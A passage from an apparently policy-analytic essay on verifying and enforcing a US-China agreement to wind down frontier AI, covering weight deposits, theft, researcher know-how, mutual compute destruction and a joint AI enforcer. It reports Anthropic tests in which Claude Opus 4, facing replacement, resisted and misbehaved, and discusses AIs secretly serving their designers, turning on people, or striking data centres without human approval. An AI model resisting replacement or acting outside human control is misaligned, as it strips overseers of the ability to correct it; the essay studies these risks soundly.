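Open models give neither rival a lead, because both can use them, but every other country can use them too. If the parties want a low level of capability after the drawdown, they have to restrict new releases while negotiating, because each stronger release permanently raises the lowest level they can reach. MIRI's draft treaty would let people go on using existing models, so inspectors at a data centre would first have to find out whether its chips were running an existing model or training a new one. A saved copy of a permitted model would break no rule, so the dispute would be about stronger models that governments or companies had never published.

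### Delete, deposit or keep

The parties could try to delete those stronger models, lock them away under joint keys, deposit them with a third party, or openly let each side keep its own. To compare these options, suppose, as before, that detection takes three months and a decision takes one. Suppose also that both sides have enough chips, that restoring the prohibited capability takes one month with the old weights and twelve without them, and that a third party takes a month to release a deposit. The table gives the violator's lead in months, calculated with the timing formula from these invented figures.

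| Old weights | Lead without a secret copy | Lead with a secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides delete them | 4 | 15 |
| Locked away, opened only with both sides' keys | 4 | 15 |
| Locked away, with a third party able to release them | −6 | 5 |
| Both sides keep them openly | 4 | 4 |

Deleting the stored weights works well if both sides are honest. Breakout and rebuilding would each take twelve months, which would leave the rival eight months to stop a violator after deciding to act, and thieves would have no weights to steal. But if one side has secretly kept a copy, its breakout takes only a month, while the honest side still needs twelve. Since neither side can check whether the other has kept a copy, each has a reason to keep one in case the other has.

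With joint keys, the file stays encrypted and neither government can open it alone. A mathematical technique can split the key so that one part is useless without the other. If one government violates the agreement, however, it will refuse to provide its part, so the victim can't open its own deposit and needs as long to recover as if it had deleted the file. Joint keys therefore improve on deletion mainly when both sides want the old models back, for instance because the joint successor has failed.

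A third party could solve this problem. Each file might require its owner's key plus one from either the rival or a neutral custodian. Both would withhold their keys from a violator, but the custodian could give its key to the victim, which would then recover in two months instead of twelve. A violator that had secretly copied its weights before the deposit would still have a lead, but it would be five months instead of fifteen. The deposit protects an honest government against a copy that nobody can find, which neither deletion nor joint keys can do.

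Much would then depend on the custodian. A violator could accuse its rival first and ask for its own deposit back, and the custodian would have to decide who was telling the truth while two great powers put pressure on it. If the decision took eleven months instead of one, a violator with a secret copy would again have a fifteen-month lead. Each owner has a good reason to deposit the genuine file, because its own recovery depends on it. The custodian could record a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file to show later that nobody had altered it.

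The rival may also want to know how capable the deposited model is. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run computations without revealing the contents to each other. They think such a system could be ready after a few years of serious effort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes testing a model inside a secure area of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. It warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that evaluators can't yet keep up with what frontier models can do. Weak chip security could also expose an encrypted deposit when someone decrypts it for testing, a step the custodian never has to take if the model is only being stored.

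If both sides keep their old models openly, a secret copy gives a violator no further advantage, so neither has a reason to hide one. The disadvantage is that a violator can break out in only a month, two months before its rival notices. Slower access to chips could make up for this. If the declared chips take six months to reconnect and both sides have few other chips, a breakout takes seven months, and the rival has three months left to stop it. Open retention therefore depends on the chip controls described in the previous section much more than deletion or a deposit does.

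On these figures, a deposit with a reliable custodian is best, and open retention with slow chips is next best. Deletion would be better than open retention only if each side had some other reason to believe its rival had kept nothing.

### Keeping the files from thieves

Every model the parties keep is also a target for theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees but not attackers with more resources. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for level 5, at which a defender could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. An agreement between two such powers would need that level of protection.

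A retired model is easier to protect than one in use because it needs no network connection. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that someone with unthrottled access can easily copy even a file of several terabytes. Copying a ten-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at ten gigabits a second, but almost four months at one megabyte a second, which gives the defender much longer to notice. If the file is on drives in a vault, the thief has to get into the building or recruit someone who works there.

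Deletion leaves thieves nothing to steal except secret copies, which may be less well guarded because few people can know about them. Open retention leaves at least one store of weights in each country. A custodian adds another location, but a thief who took the encrypted file from it would also need two keys. The side with the weaker last model has more to gain from theft, since a stolen copy would both shorten its breakout time and give it a model as good as its rival's. A third country that stole a copy would gain a capability that two great powers had given up, without being bound by their agreement.

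### Other reasons to keep old models

Some reasons for keeping old models are unrelated to deterrence. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. Anthropic wants researchers to be able to compare old models with new ones, and some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

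Anthropic also gives a safety reason for preserving weights. In fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced, the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means. When it had no other option, it misbehaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. A drawdown would retire the most capable systems in both countries, which would be the best able to resist if they wanted to avoid deletion. Promising to preserve their weights might weaken their motive to resist. However, the evidence comes from fictional scenarios and does not show that a model would trust such a promise.

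Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can ask for access. The company doesn't promise continued access to every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves, whereas storing the weights costs little. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* says its author had seen no other AI company go as far. *Model weight preservation* calls the commitment a good precedent but argues that the case that it directly benefits the models is weaker than it first appears.

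A treaty that required deletion would force Anthropic to break this promise and would destroy evidence. Investigators can learn from logs what an AI did in an accident, but to find the cause, they may have to rerun the same version and change the inputs one at a time. They would especially need the old models if the joint successor began to misbehave. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the successor secretly serves the AIs that designed it, and anyone who suspected this would want to examine those AIs.

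Researchers could do this work at the custodian's site, where both sides could watch. They would need few chips, but even 16 H100s could run hundreds of copies of a model like Qwen3, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were running as well as count them.

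## Researchers and know-how

A violator with a saved model and a warehouse of chips still needs people who can run the model on those chips and then improve it. So does a government that has to rebuild because its rival has cheated. If those people have spent ten years in other jobs, B and R could both be longer than estimates based only on chips and files.

### Whether the world could forget the bomb

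Schell and most of his critics assumed that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would last. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi 1995) argues that some of it would not. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they can't. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions, for example. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a longer version of the argument, suggests that two generations without design work might be enough. A government that then wanted a bomb would still have the physics textbooks, but it would have to reinvent much of the rest.

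Building the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos took far more work than some had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. An early plan provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making the detonators fire at almost exactly the same moment.

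Countries that tried to copy the American bomb did not save much time. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium design. Soviet scientists took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five years, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote down what they remembered. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses and software abroad, but in 1991, some fifteen years into its program, it was short of skilled people and still had no settled design.

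MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers used simulations of up to a million lines of code, but they relied on experience to judge which results to trust. They thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. By their estimates, the United States had only fifty to seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s.

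This evidence has weaknesses, and MacKenzie acknowledges most of them. Some designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress what only testing could teach. The delays include the time countries spent making plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Anyone rebuilding a bomb would also know that it was possible, and could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry and from makers of conventional explosives. A crude bomb may need much less skill than a modern warhead, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that somebody willing to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly.

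An American experiment in the 1960s supports this last point, at least for design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, but they didn't have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, which is where the real programmes had run into trouble.

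MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a rebuilding programme and perhaps give others time to detect it. Lost skill lengthens both B and R, so the lead stays the same only if both sides lose skill at the same rate.

Whether forgetting is desirable depends on whether peace is supposed to rest on irreversible disarmament or on the ability to rebuild. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, wants disarmament to be hard to reverse and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make it so. But a government that relies on its ability to rebuild as a deterrent would lose that deterrent as the knowledge eroded. Ford reports that some supporters of disarmament like virtual arsenals because they expect the nuclear powers to forget how to rebuild and so to disarm by accident.

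### Fogbank and the standby workforce

The United States has had to relearn parts of bomb-making even though it never gave up the bomb. In 2000 it began planning to refurbish the W-76 warhead and discovered that nobody could make one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. Almost all the workers who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left, and they had kept few records of the process. Engineers developed a new process, but its product didn't quite match the original. They succeeded only in 2008, a year after the refurbishment was due to start, and at first they didn't know what had fixed the problem. Later study found that the old process had accidentally added an impurity that the material needed, while the new one had made it too pure. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity either, so even perfect notes might not have helped.

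Plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, took longer. American production stopped in 1989, when the Rocky Flats factory in Colorado closed. Los Alamos delivered a new pit in 2003, but it used cast metal instead of the wrought metal used at Rocky Flats, which slightly changed how the pit performed. No new pit passed official review until 2007. Lost skill was only part of the problem, because the new plants also had to meet stricter safety and environmental rules. A government in a crisis might waive those rules and go faster.

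The nuclear weapons experts Ford interviewed doubted that a country could keep a standby workforce for decades after abolition. Weapons designers pass on their craft through something close to apprenticeship, and in the late 1990s about 60% of those at Los Alamos were already between 50 and 65. During the Cold War, the laboratories could offer scientists hard problems of obvious national importance. In a standby programme, scientists would spend their careers preparing for work that everyone hoped they would never do, and the best would probably leave first.

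Ford expects skills to fade unevenly, since a dictatorship might order its scientists to stay, and fears that one country could end up with a monopoly because the others had forgotten more. Mazarr thought this problem was rather easy to solve, since a difference of a few hundred weapons would not let either side destroy the other's forces in a first strike. Ford's argument is stronger, because one surprise like Fogbank could add years to a violator's lead.

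A government could easily underestimate R because it may not notice how much know-how it has lost. When the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, staff at the weapons laboratories came to trust their computer calculations more, especially after some of the older designers had left. Gusterson (2005) describes the laboratories training a new generation on simulations after testing ended again in the 1990s. One precaution is to prepare a simpler design in advance. An expert asked Ford whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22 fighter from scratch or just a biplane.

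### Germany's army of leaders

Skills last much better if people go on using them, even on a small scale. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. Soldiers had to serve for twelve years and officers for twenty-five, to stop Germany from building up a reserve by training large numbers of men for short periods. But long service also gave the army time to train its men for posts above their own. The treaty set no limit on sergeants and corporals, so the army had a great many. It was not allowed tanks, but it practised tank warfare using cars covered in wood and canvas to look like them.

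Other preparations were secret. The treaty had abolished the general staff, but it survived as the Truppenamt, or Troop Office. German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925, and tank crews trained near Kazan from 1929. Both schools closed in 1933, after only a few hundred men had trained there.

Germany had ten divisions at the start of 1933. In March 1935 it announced conscription and a target of 36 divisions, and by September 1939 it could mobilise about a hundred. The cadre of trained leaders made this growth possible but wasn't enough by itself, and Germany also drew on First World War veterans, militarised police and a large industrial economy. Most German men born between 1901 and 1913 had never had any military training, because the small army had no room for them.

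Expansion therefore took more than six years, and it was public for over four of them. France and Britain had plenty of warning and did little to stop it, so the cadre succeeded largely because C was so long. An AI drawdown that kept a few hundred of each country's best researchers in one permitted laboratory for twenty years could create a similar cadre, though the negotiators might see the small number as a safeguard.

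### What AI researchers have written down

AI companies keep far better records than the makers of Fogbank did. Their training code, experimental results and internal messages are already on computers, and a government could archive most of them cheaply. The archive would still leave out some of what experienced staff know about keeping thousands of chips working together for months, and about which results from small experiments will hold at full scale.

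Engineers have already turned part of this knowledge into software. When Meta trained a language model on 992 chips for *OPT* (2022), hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. An archive could preserve that software, but getting it to run on different chips might take a lot of work.

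Judging experiments is harder to automate or write down. A company can afford very few full-scale training runs, and researchers can't tell from a good final result which of many changes produced it. Weapons designers had the same difficulty with nuclear tests, which measured the combined effect of everything that happened inside the bomb.

Even so, AI skills would probably fade more slowly than weapons skills. Under almost any floor, engineers would still run permitted models and universities would still teach the mathematics. A failed training run wastes weeks and electricity, whereas a nuclear test is expensive and visible around the world. If the agreement allowed small training runs, researchers could practise on them, much as German soldiers did with imitation tanks, though they would learn less about the problems that appear only with very large numbers of chips.

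### Banning research or publishing it

A draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team would stop some of this practice. It would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Citizens of member countries could not legally fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and those who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue it would risk arrest.

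The team worries that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of emigrants could greatly help a project outside the treaty. A member country might also secretly send its own research abroad. To discourage both, the treaty would have inspectors interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. It would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for anyone else to hire. These measures seem sensible, but an AI researcher, unlike a weapons designer, wouldn't need a laboratory abroad and could help a foreign project by sending messages from home.

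Under Plan A, by contrast, everyone could see anything that any one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation group METR. Outsiders could also run any experiment that a company's own staff could run. The weights would stay locked away, even from researchers. The author likes the plan because outsiders could check whether a company was obeying a rule by looking. At present METR has to send companies questionnaires, which a friend of the author's compared to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

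Banning research and publishing it affect a secret lead differently. Suppose a covert team can make AI methods 30% more efficient each year on its own. If nobody else does any research, its methods will be 3.7 times as efficient as everyone else's after five years. Now suppose everyone else publishes work that doubles efficiency each year. The covert team will still be no more than 3.7 times ahead after five years, and probably less, because others will make some of the same discoveries. But by adding its own work to theirs, it will have made its methods about 119 times as efficient as they were at the start. Publication is therefore the better policy if a violator's advantage depends on being ahead of its rival, and a ban is better if the danger comes from reaching some absolute level of capability.

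A ban also puts the honest side at a disadvantage, because its researchers get out of practice while the covert team keeps working. Ford feared this uneven forgetting. Publication keeps both sides in practice, but unlike a ban, it can't be reversed.

Publication also makes secrecy easier to notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn that they must be working on a bomb. (Mackenzie and Spinardi note that Soviet intelligence had already learned of the research in September 1941.) Forty good researchers who suddenly stop publishing will attract attention if everyone else still publishes, but making research illegal would remove this signal because nobody would expect papers from them.

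### When a saved model does the research

A saved model might supply some of the missing skill. MacKenzie mentions in passing that tacit knowledge is a major barrier to giving intelligent machines human skills. Training now overcomes part of that barrier, because a model can learn skills that nobody has managed to write down. The argument that a technology can be uninvented depends on skills dying with the people who have them, so it is weaker for AI to the extent that models can do researchers' work.

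How far AI models can do researchers' work is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to intervene in more than half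 of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

An independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), found a similar limit. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model gave similar results on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but the study suggests that the agents were weak in research judgement, which is also the hardest skill to preserve in an archive. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the engineering was what took so many people.

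A saved model that does a quarter of the research would not make up for a dispersed workforce. Suppose rebuilding takes 1,000 person-years of work and a government can find only 100 suitable people, who would need ten years on their own. If the model does 26% of the work, they need 7.4 years. At 90% they need one year, and at 99% about five weeks. The example assumes that the work divides neatly and that there are enough chips to run the model. On those assumptions, dispersing researchers would still slow rebuilding considerably today, but it would lose most of its effect if models came to do nearly all of the work. A drawdown that began after that point would have to rely on controlling chips and weights.

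### Whether retained teams deter

Each side could openly keep a team of researchers so that it could rebuild if the other cheated. A rival would know who they were and roughly how many there were, and would probably see signs of expansion before the team was large enough to do much. A surprise attack could wreck a reserve of chips within hours, but it would be unlikely to reach every researcher in a scattered team. These are good qualities in a deterrent, provided the team can get chips when it needs them.

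Such a team could also do useful work in the meantime. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended that its international authority do research on atomic explosives, because only experts at the forefront of the subject could tell which activities were dangerous. Ford makes the same argument for keeping weapons designers after abolition. AI researchers could likewise serve as inspectors, which would keep their skills current and might persuade good people to stay. But they would also learn a lot about the other side's methods and take that knowledge home.

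It is hard to know what a team is doing. Research into how a dangerous model works can also teach people how to build one, and an interviewer may not be able to tell which purpose a researcher has in mind. Researchers' loyalty is also uncertain, though this can help the other side, as it did when Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The chance that an insider will expose a secret program, as Pasechnik did, depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each member of a covert team has a 1% chance of exposing it each year, independently of the others. A team of fifty then has about a 40% chance of exposure each year and would almost certainly not stay secret for ten years. A team of five has about a 5% chance each year and a 60% chance of staying secret for ten years. If saved models let five people do the work of fifty, a hidden project would move faster and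 its staff would be much less likely to expose it.

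## Answering a breakout: rebuild, destroy or rely on a joint system

An insider may expose a covert project, but exposure won't stop it unless the other side acts. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his 1961 Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?". He thought the disarmament debate focused on catching violators and neglected what would happen to them afterwards. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé believed that a government might cheat even if it expected inspectors to notice, provided it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Inspection therefore deters cheating only if the victim can respond and the violator believes the victim will.

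Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed four things a violator might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on reckless ones, and that the injured country might not want to spoil its other plans by punishing an evasion that had already succeeded.

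Forty years later, Roberts added that allies may not believe the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Some governments may also find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. In an AI drawdown, the best evidence might be an intercepted message or an informant's report, and publishing it could teach the violator how to hide better. The UN Security Council would be little help in a dispute between the United States and China, since each has a veto.

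### Rebuilding

The victim can rebuild in time if the lead, D + C + R − B, is shorter than E, the time a violator needs to turn its new capability into a lasting advantage. Otherwise, the victim needs another response.

Iklé's objection applies even when rebuilding comes in time. Rebuilding only restores the balance, so a violator can reason, in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose a successful breakout is worth 100 to the violator, and a failed one returns both sides to their position before the agreement, which the violator likes at least as much as the agreement. A 10% chance of success is then worth 10, with no risk of loss. To cancel that gain, the violator would have to lose about 11 if the breakout failed. With a 30% chance of success, it would have to lose about 43.

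The prospect of another AI race may itself deter a breakout, because two governments that signed an agreement for fear of losing control of their systems would both be worse off racing again. But it would not deter a leader who never shared that fear, and an agreement meant to last for decades has to survive several changes of leader.

Iklé wanted victims to go beyond restoration and be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race, so that the violator might end up weaker than if it had kept its word. With AI, this would mean answering a breach by racing harder. That threat is hard to believe if the rival knows the victim thinks a fast race could kill everyone.

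### Destroying the violator's chips

A victim could instead punish a violator by destroying what it has built. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, relies on large AI projects being easy to find and damage. Each power watches the others' data centres. If one power seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the rest, a rival sabotages the project, perhaps with a cyberattack that spoils a training run. If that fails, the rival can attack the data centre or its power supply.

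This deterrent needs no treaty, but it could start a war if one side misreads the other. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Mutually assured compute destruction is a treaty arrangement that lets each side destroy or disable the other's AI chips if the agreement is broken. It is central to Plan A, the US-Chinese deal described earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need a regular coded message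 from the rival country and would stop working without it.

If the United States then began a forbidden intelligence explosion, China would withhold the codes and send troops to seize the buildings in Mongolia. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips to stop China capturing them. The United States would do the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Both countries would lose what they had built since the deal, which should return them roughly to where they started. Chips made before the deal, or stored in the proportions it sets, would survive.

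Plan A uses both methods because each has its doubters. Politicians may suspect that engineers can get round a coded message, while other people can't imagine Washington agreeing to put its data centres in Mongolia. A clear advantage of foreign sites is that China wouldn't have to fire missiles at Northern Virginia, which could easily start a world war. The host countries would also gain a good deal of power, since they could destroy the data centres themselves. Kokotajlo regards this as a large concession to them, and says that if Canada refuses, some other country will probably accept.

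### Three obstacles to mutual destruction

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detection might take days, while he estimates that an intelligence explosion on the chips of 2040 could be over in a day or less. If the violator had already copied its weights and findings elsewhere, it would stay ahead even after losing its data centres.

Kokotajlo proposes that research clusters publish their logs in real time. A company audited once a month has a month between visits in which to cheat, and the auditor may not recognise a dangerous experiment that looks like harmless safety research. Rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise to recognise it and a strong incentive to complain. The proposal is a good one if the logs are genuine, but the violator Davidson describes would start by tampering with the equipment that produces them.

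The second obstacle is that the violator could prepare for the attack. It might secretly disable the shutdown circuits in its chips, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in soldiers to guard the data centres. Davidson suggests banning the owner's military from the host country and its surroundings. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, but China and Europe could instead agree to run an intelligence explosion together.

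Davidson worries most about whether the victim would choose to act. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. With compute destruction, the same fear of retaliation protects the violator. If the United States cheats, China may not destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in return.

China would also fall further behind. On Plan A's figures for 2040, the American advantage in chips would start at 1.75 to 1 (Davidson rounds this to 2 to 1) and rise to 10 to 1 once only the stored chips were left. By enforcing the agreement, China would cut its own share of the two countries' combined computing power from 36% to 9%.

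If China were the violator, the same act would raise the American share from 64% to 91%. The threat is therefore much more believable against China than against the United States. Equal stored reserves would reverse the problem, since China would gain from the destruction and the United States would lose. The balance would stay unchanged only if the stored chips were in the same proportion as the working ones, 35 to 20, and the parties would have to adjust the stores whenever that proportion changed.

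But the ratio does not settle what China should do. Once the United States is days ahead in a race that lasts a day, having more than half as many chips won't keep China from losing. Enforcement would put both sides back on their old chips, and the explosion might then take about a year. China would be further behind, but it would have months to threaten, bargain or attack the remaining American sites. Davidson's argument is strongest if Chinese leaders think they can still win the fast race, or that an American victory would be tolerable.

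They would also have to accept enormous damage. Destroying the chips is not enough, because the violator could use its factories and robots to make more. Plan A therefore also puts the factories and robots within the rival's reach, in special economic zones, and by the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia lobbied successfully against controls on its chips, and that the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

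A threat to enforce an agreement is less believable when the enforcer would lose more by carrying it out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government would lose 100 from a successful violation, and enforcement would prevent that. If it would lose 10 by enforcing, a government weighing the two losses should act once it thinks the violation is at least 10% likely to succeed. If it would lose 60, it should wait until the chance is 60%, which may be too late. Under Plan A, the loss from enforcement moves towards the higher figure as economies come to depend on AI. A drawdown would leave fewer chips doing less essential work, so the threat to destroy them would remain more believable.

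### Kokotajlo's reply, and a different objection

When 80,000 Hours put Davidson's argument to him, Kokotajlo agreed that the costs would be huge and said they should be. If the costs were low, he argued, governments might destroy each other's chips over a tariff. If the costs were high, they would do it only to stop something they feared more, such as a rival about to conquer the world, and would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

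Kokotajlo also described how the threat might fail. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and US companies announce that they can now let their systems improve themselves. Other governments are worried but half persuaded. They may be "too chicken to blow up the data centres" and so can only hope that the Americans are right. He still prefers this to the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the risks.

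This is a reasonable argument for preferring Plan A to no agreement, but even by this argument the threat covers only extreme violations. A government could advance in steps, each alarming its rival slightly less than the loss of the rival's own data centres would. Heinonen warned of a similar "creep-out" in Iran.

A critic of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that it provides very little between shouting and destruction for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic says agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules do, and asks whether Plan A would mean regular repeats of the Cuban missile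 crisis. A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly accept a better proposal. The critic suspects there isn't one, because any procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing.

The critic also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and AI experts often disagree. A government could exploit that uncertainty. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might trigger the destruction just to gain on the United States.

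Davidson fears that governments would not carry out the threat when it was needed, while the critic fears that one of them would carry it out for another reason. Both could be right, because a government will compare its position before and after the destruction whether or not anyone has cheated. By Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States would be somewhat tempted to act too soon, and China would have some reason not to act at all.

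Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would solve the problem of people being unwilling to order a strike, but make mistakes much more serious. If the system had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 31%. With a daily chance of one in a million, it would be about 0.4%, but nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing.

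The coded messages allow a milder option. If the chips could restart when the codes resumed, an alarm could stop both sides' chips for a few days while people investigated. A false alarm would then do serious but recoverable harm, so governments would be more willing to act on doubtful evidence. If a violator had bypassed the codes, its chips would keep running and reveal the bypass.

None of these schemes covers a hidden stock of chips, because undeclared chips would run without messages from the rival and would not be in Mongolia or Canada. If a government discovered that its rival had a covert project but could not find it, destroying the declared chips would punish the rival but also make the covert project relatively stronger. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is tiny beside 100 million declared ones, but it might be the largest AI project left after those were destroyed. So mutual destruction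 is a response to open breakout or to cheating on declared chips. Against secret breakout, the victim has to find the hidden site or keep an AI system running that can match it.

### A joint system as the enforcer

After a complete handover, each country might have almost no AI of its own, but a joint successor could keep running. A violator with 100,000 hidden chips would then face a working system with perhaps 100 million chips, and its small advantage over the other country would matter much less. This is the best argument for combining a drawdown with a joint system. It assumes that the system stays ahead of anything a party can build in secret, that it can act against one of its founders, that both founders trust it, and that neither can seize it.

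The first looks easiest to satisfy. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with very few chips should also expect the large open projects to do it in months. Forethought uses an estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a system with a thousand times as many chips as a covert project would work about 125 times as fast and could match ten years of the project's work in about 29 days.

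On that estimate, the founders could hold the joint system at a level they understood and let it advance only if they found a violation. But they would have to find the violation before the covert project finished. Experiments that take a fixed time would also slow the response, and 29 days is not long to check that a much more capable system is still safe. Kokotajlo would instead adjust the speed of the open projects so that they stayed ahead of any likely covert one. He adds that the open projects should still go fairly slowly, because a covert project would probably be stealing many of their methods.

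Acting against a founder is harder. Thomas Schelling considered a similar problem in 1962, when plans for total disarmament often included an international military force. He observed that a force stronger than any combination of national forces would amount to a world government. A weaker force might police small countries but could not stop a former great power from rearming. The founders of a joint AI would face the same choice. Each would want the system to be able to stop its rival, but neither would want to give the system that power over itself.

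The AI Futures Project accepts something close to Schelling's strong version. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give AIs the final say over some powers of the state by about 2040, once researchers were very confident that the AIs were safe. Presidents would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for a leader attempting a coup. To stop a breakout, the joint system might have to do more than refuse orders and shut down a founder's data centres against its government's wishes.

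A joint system could be useful even without the power to attack a violator. If every declared chip needed the system's permission to run, it could stop the violator's declared chips without military force. It could also help the victim repair its networks, search for the hidden site and rebuild. None of this would require the violator's consent. A government would probably accept a system that could defend its rival more readily than one that could attack its own territory.

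The weakest premise of a joint system is that both founders can trust it. Each has to believe that it isn't secretly working for the other, and both have to believe that it isn't pursuing its own goals. Inspecting the whole training process together would help with the first problem, but the second is unsolved. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% even under Plan A, which would allow about a decade of research before handing over any final authority.

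If either founder could change the joint system alone, the other would have no reason to trust it, but requiring both to approve every change would let one block the repair of a fault that happened to benefit it. Other countries would have reason to worry even if the founders agreed. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario argues that any group carrying out such a plan could adopt a version that also gives it all the power. Two governments that shared the world's strongest AI would have that option, and countries that feared they would use it might start covert projects themselves.

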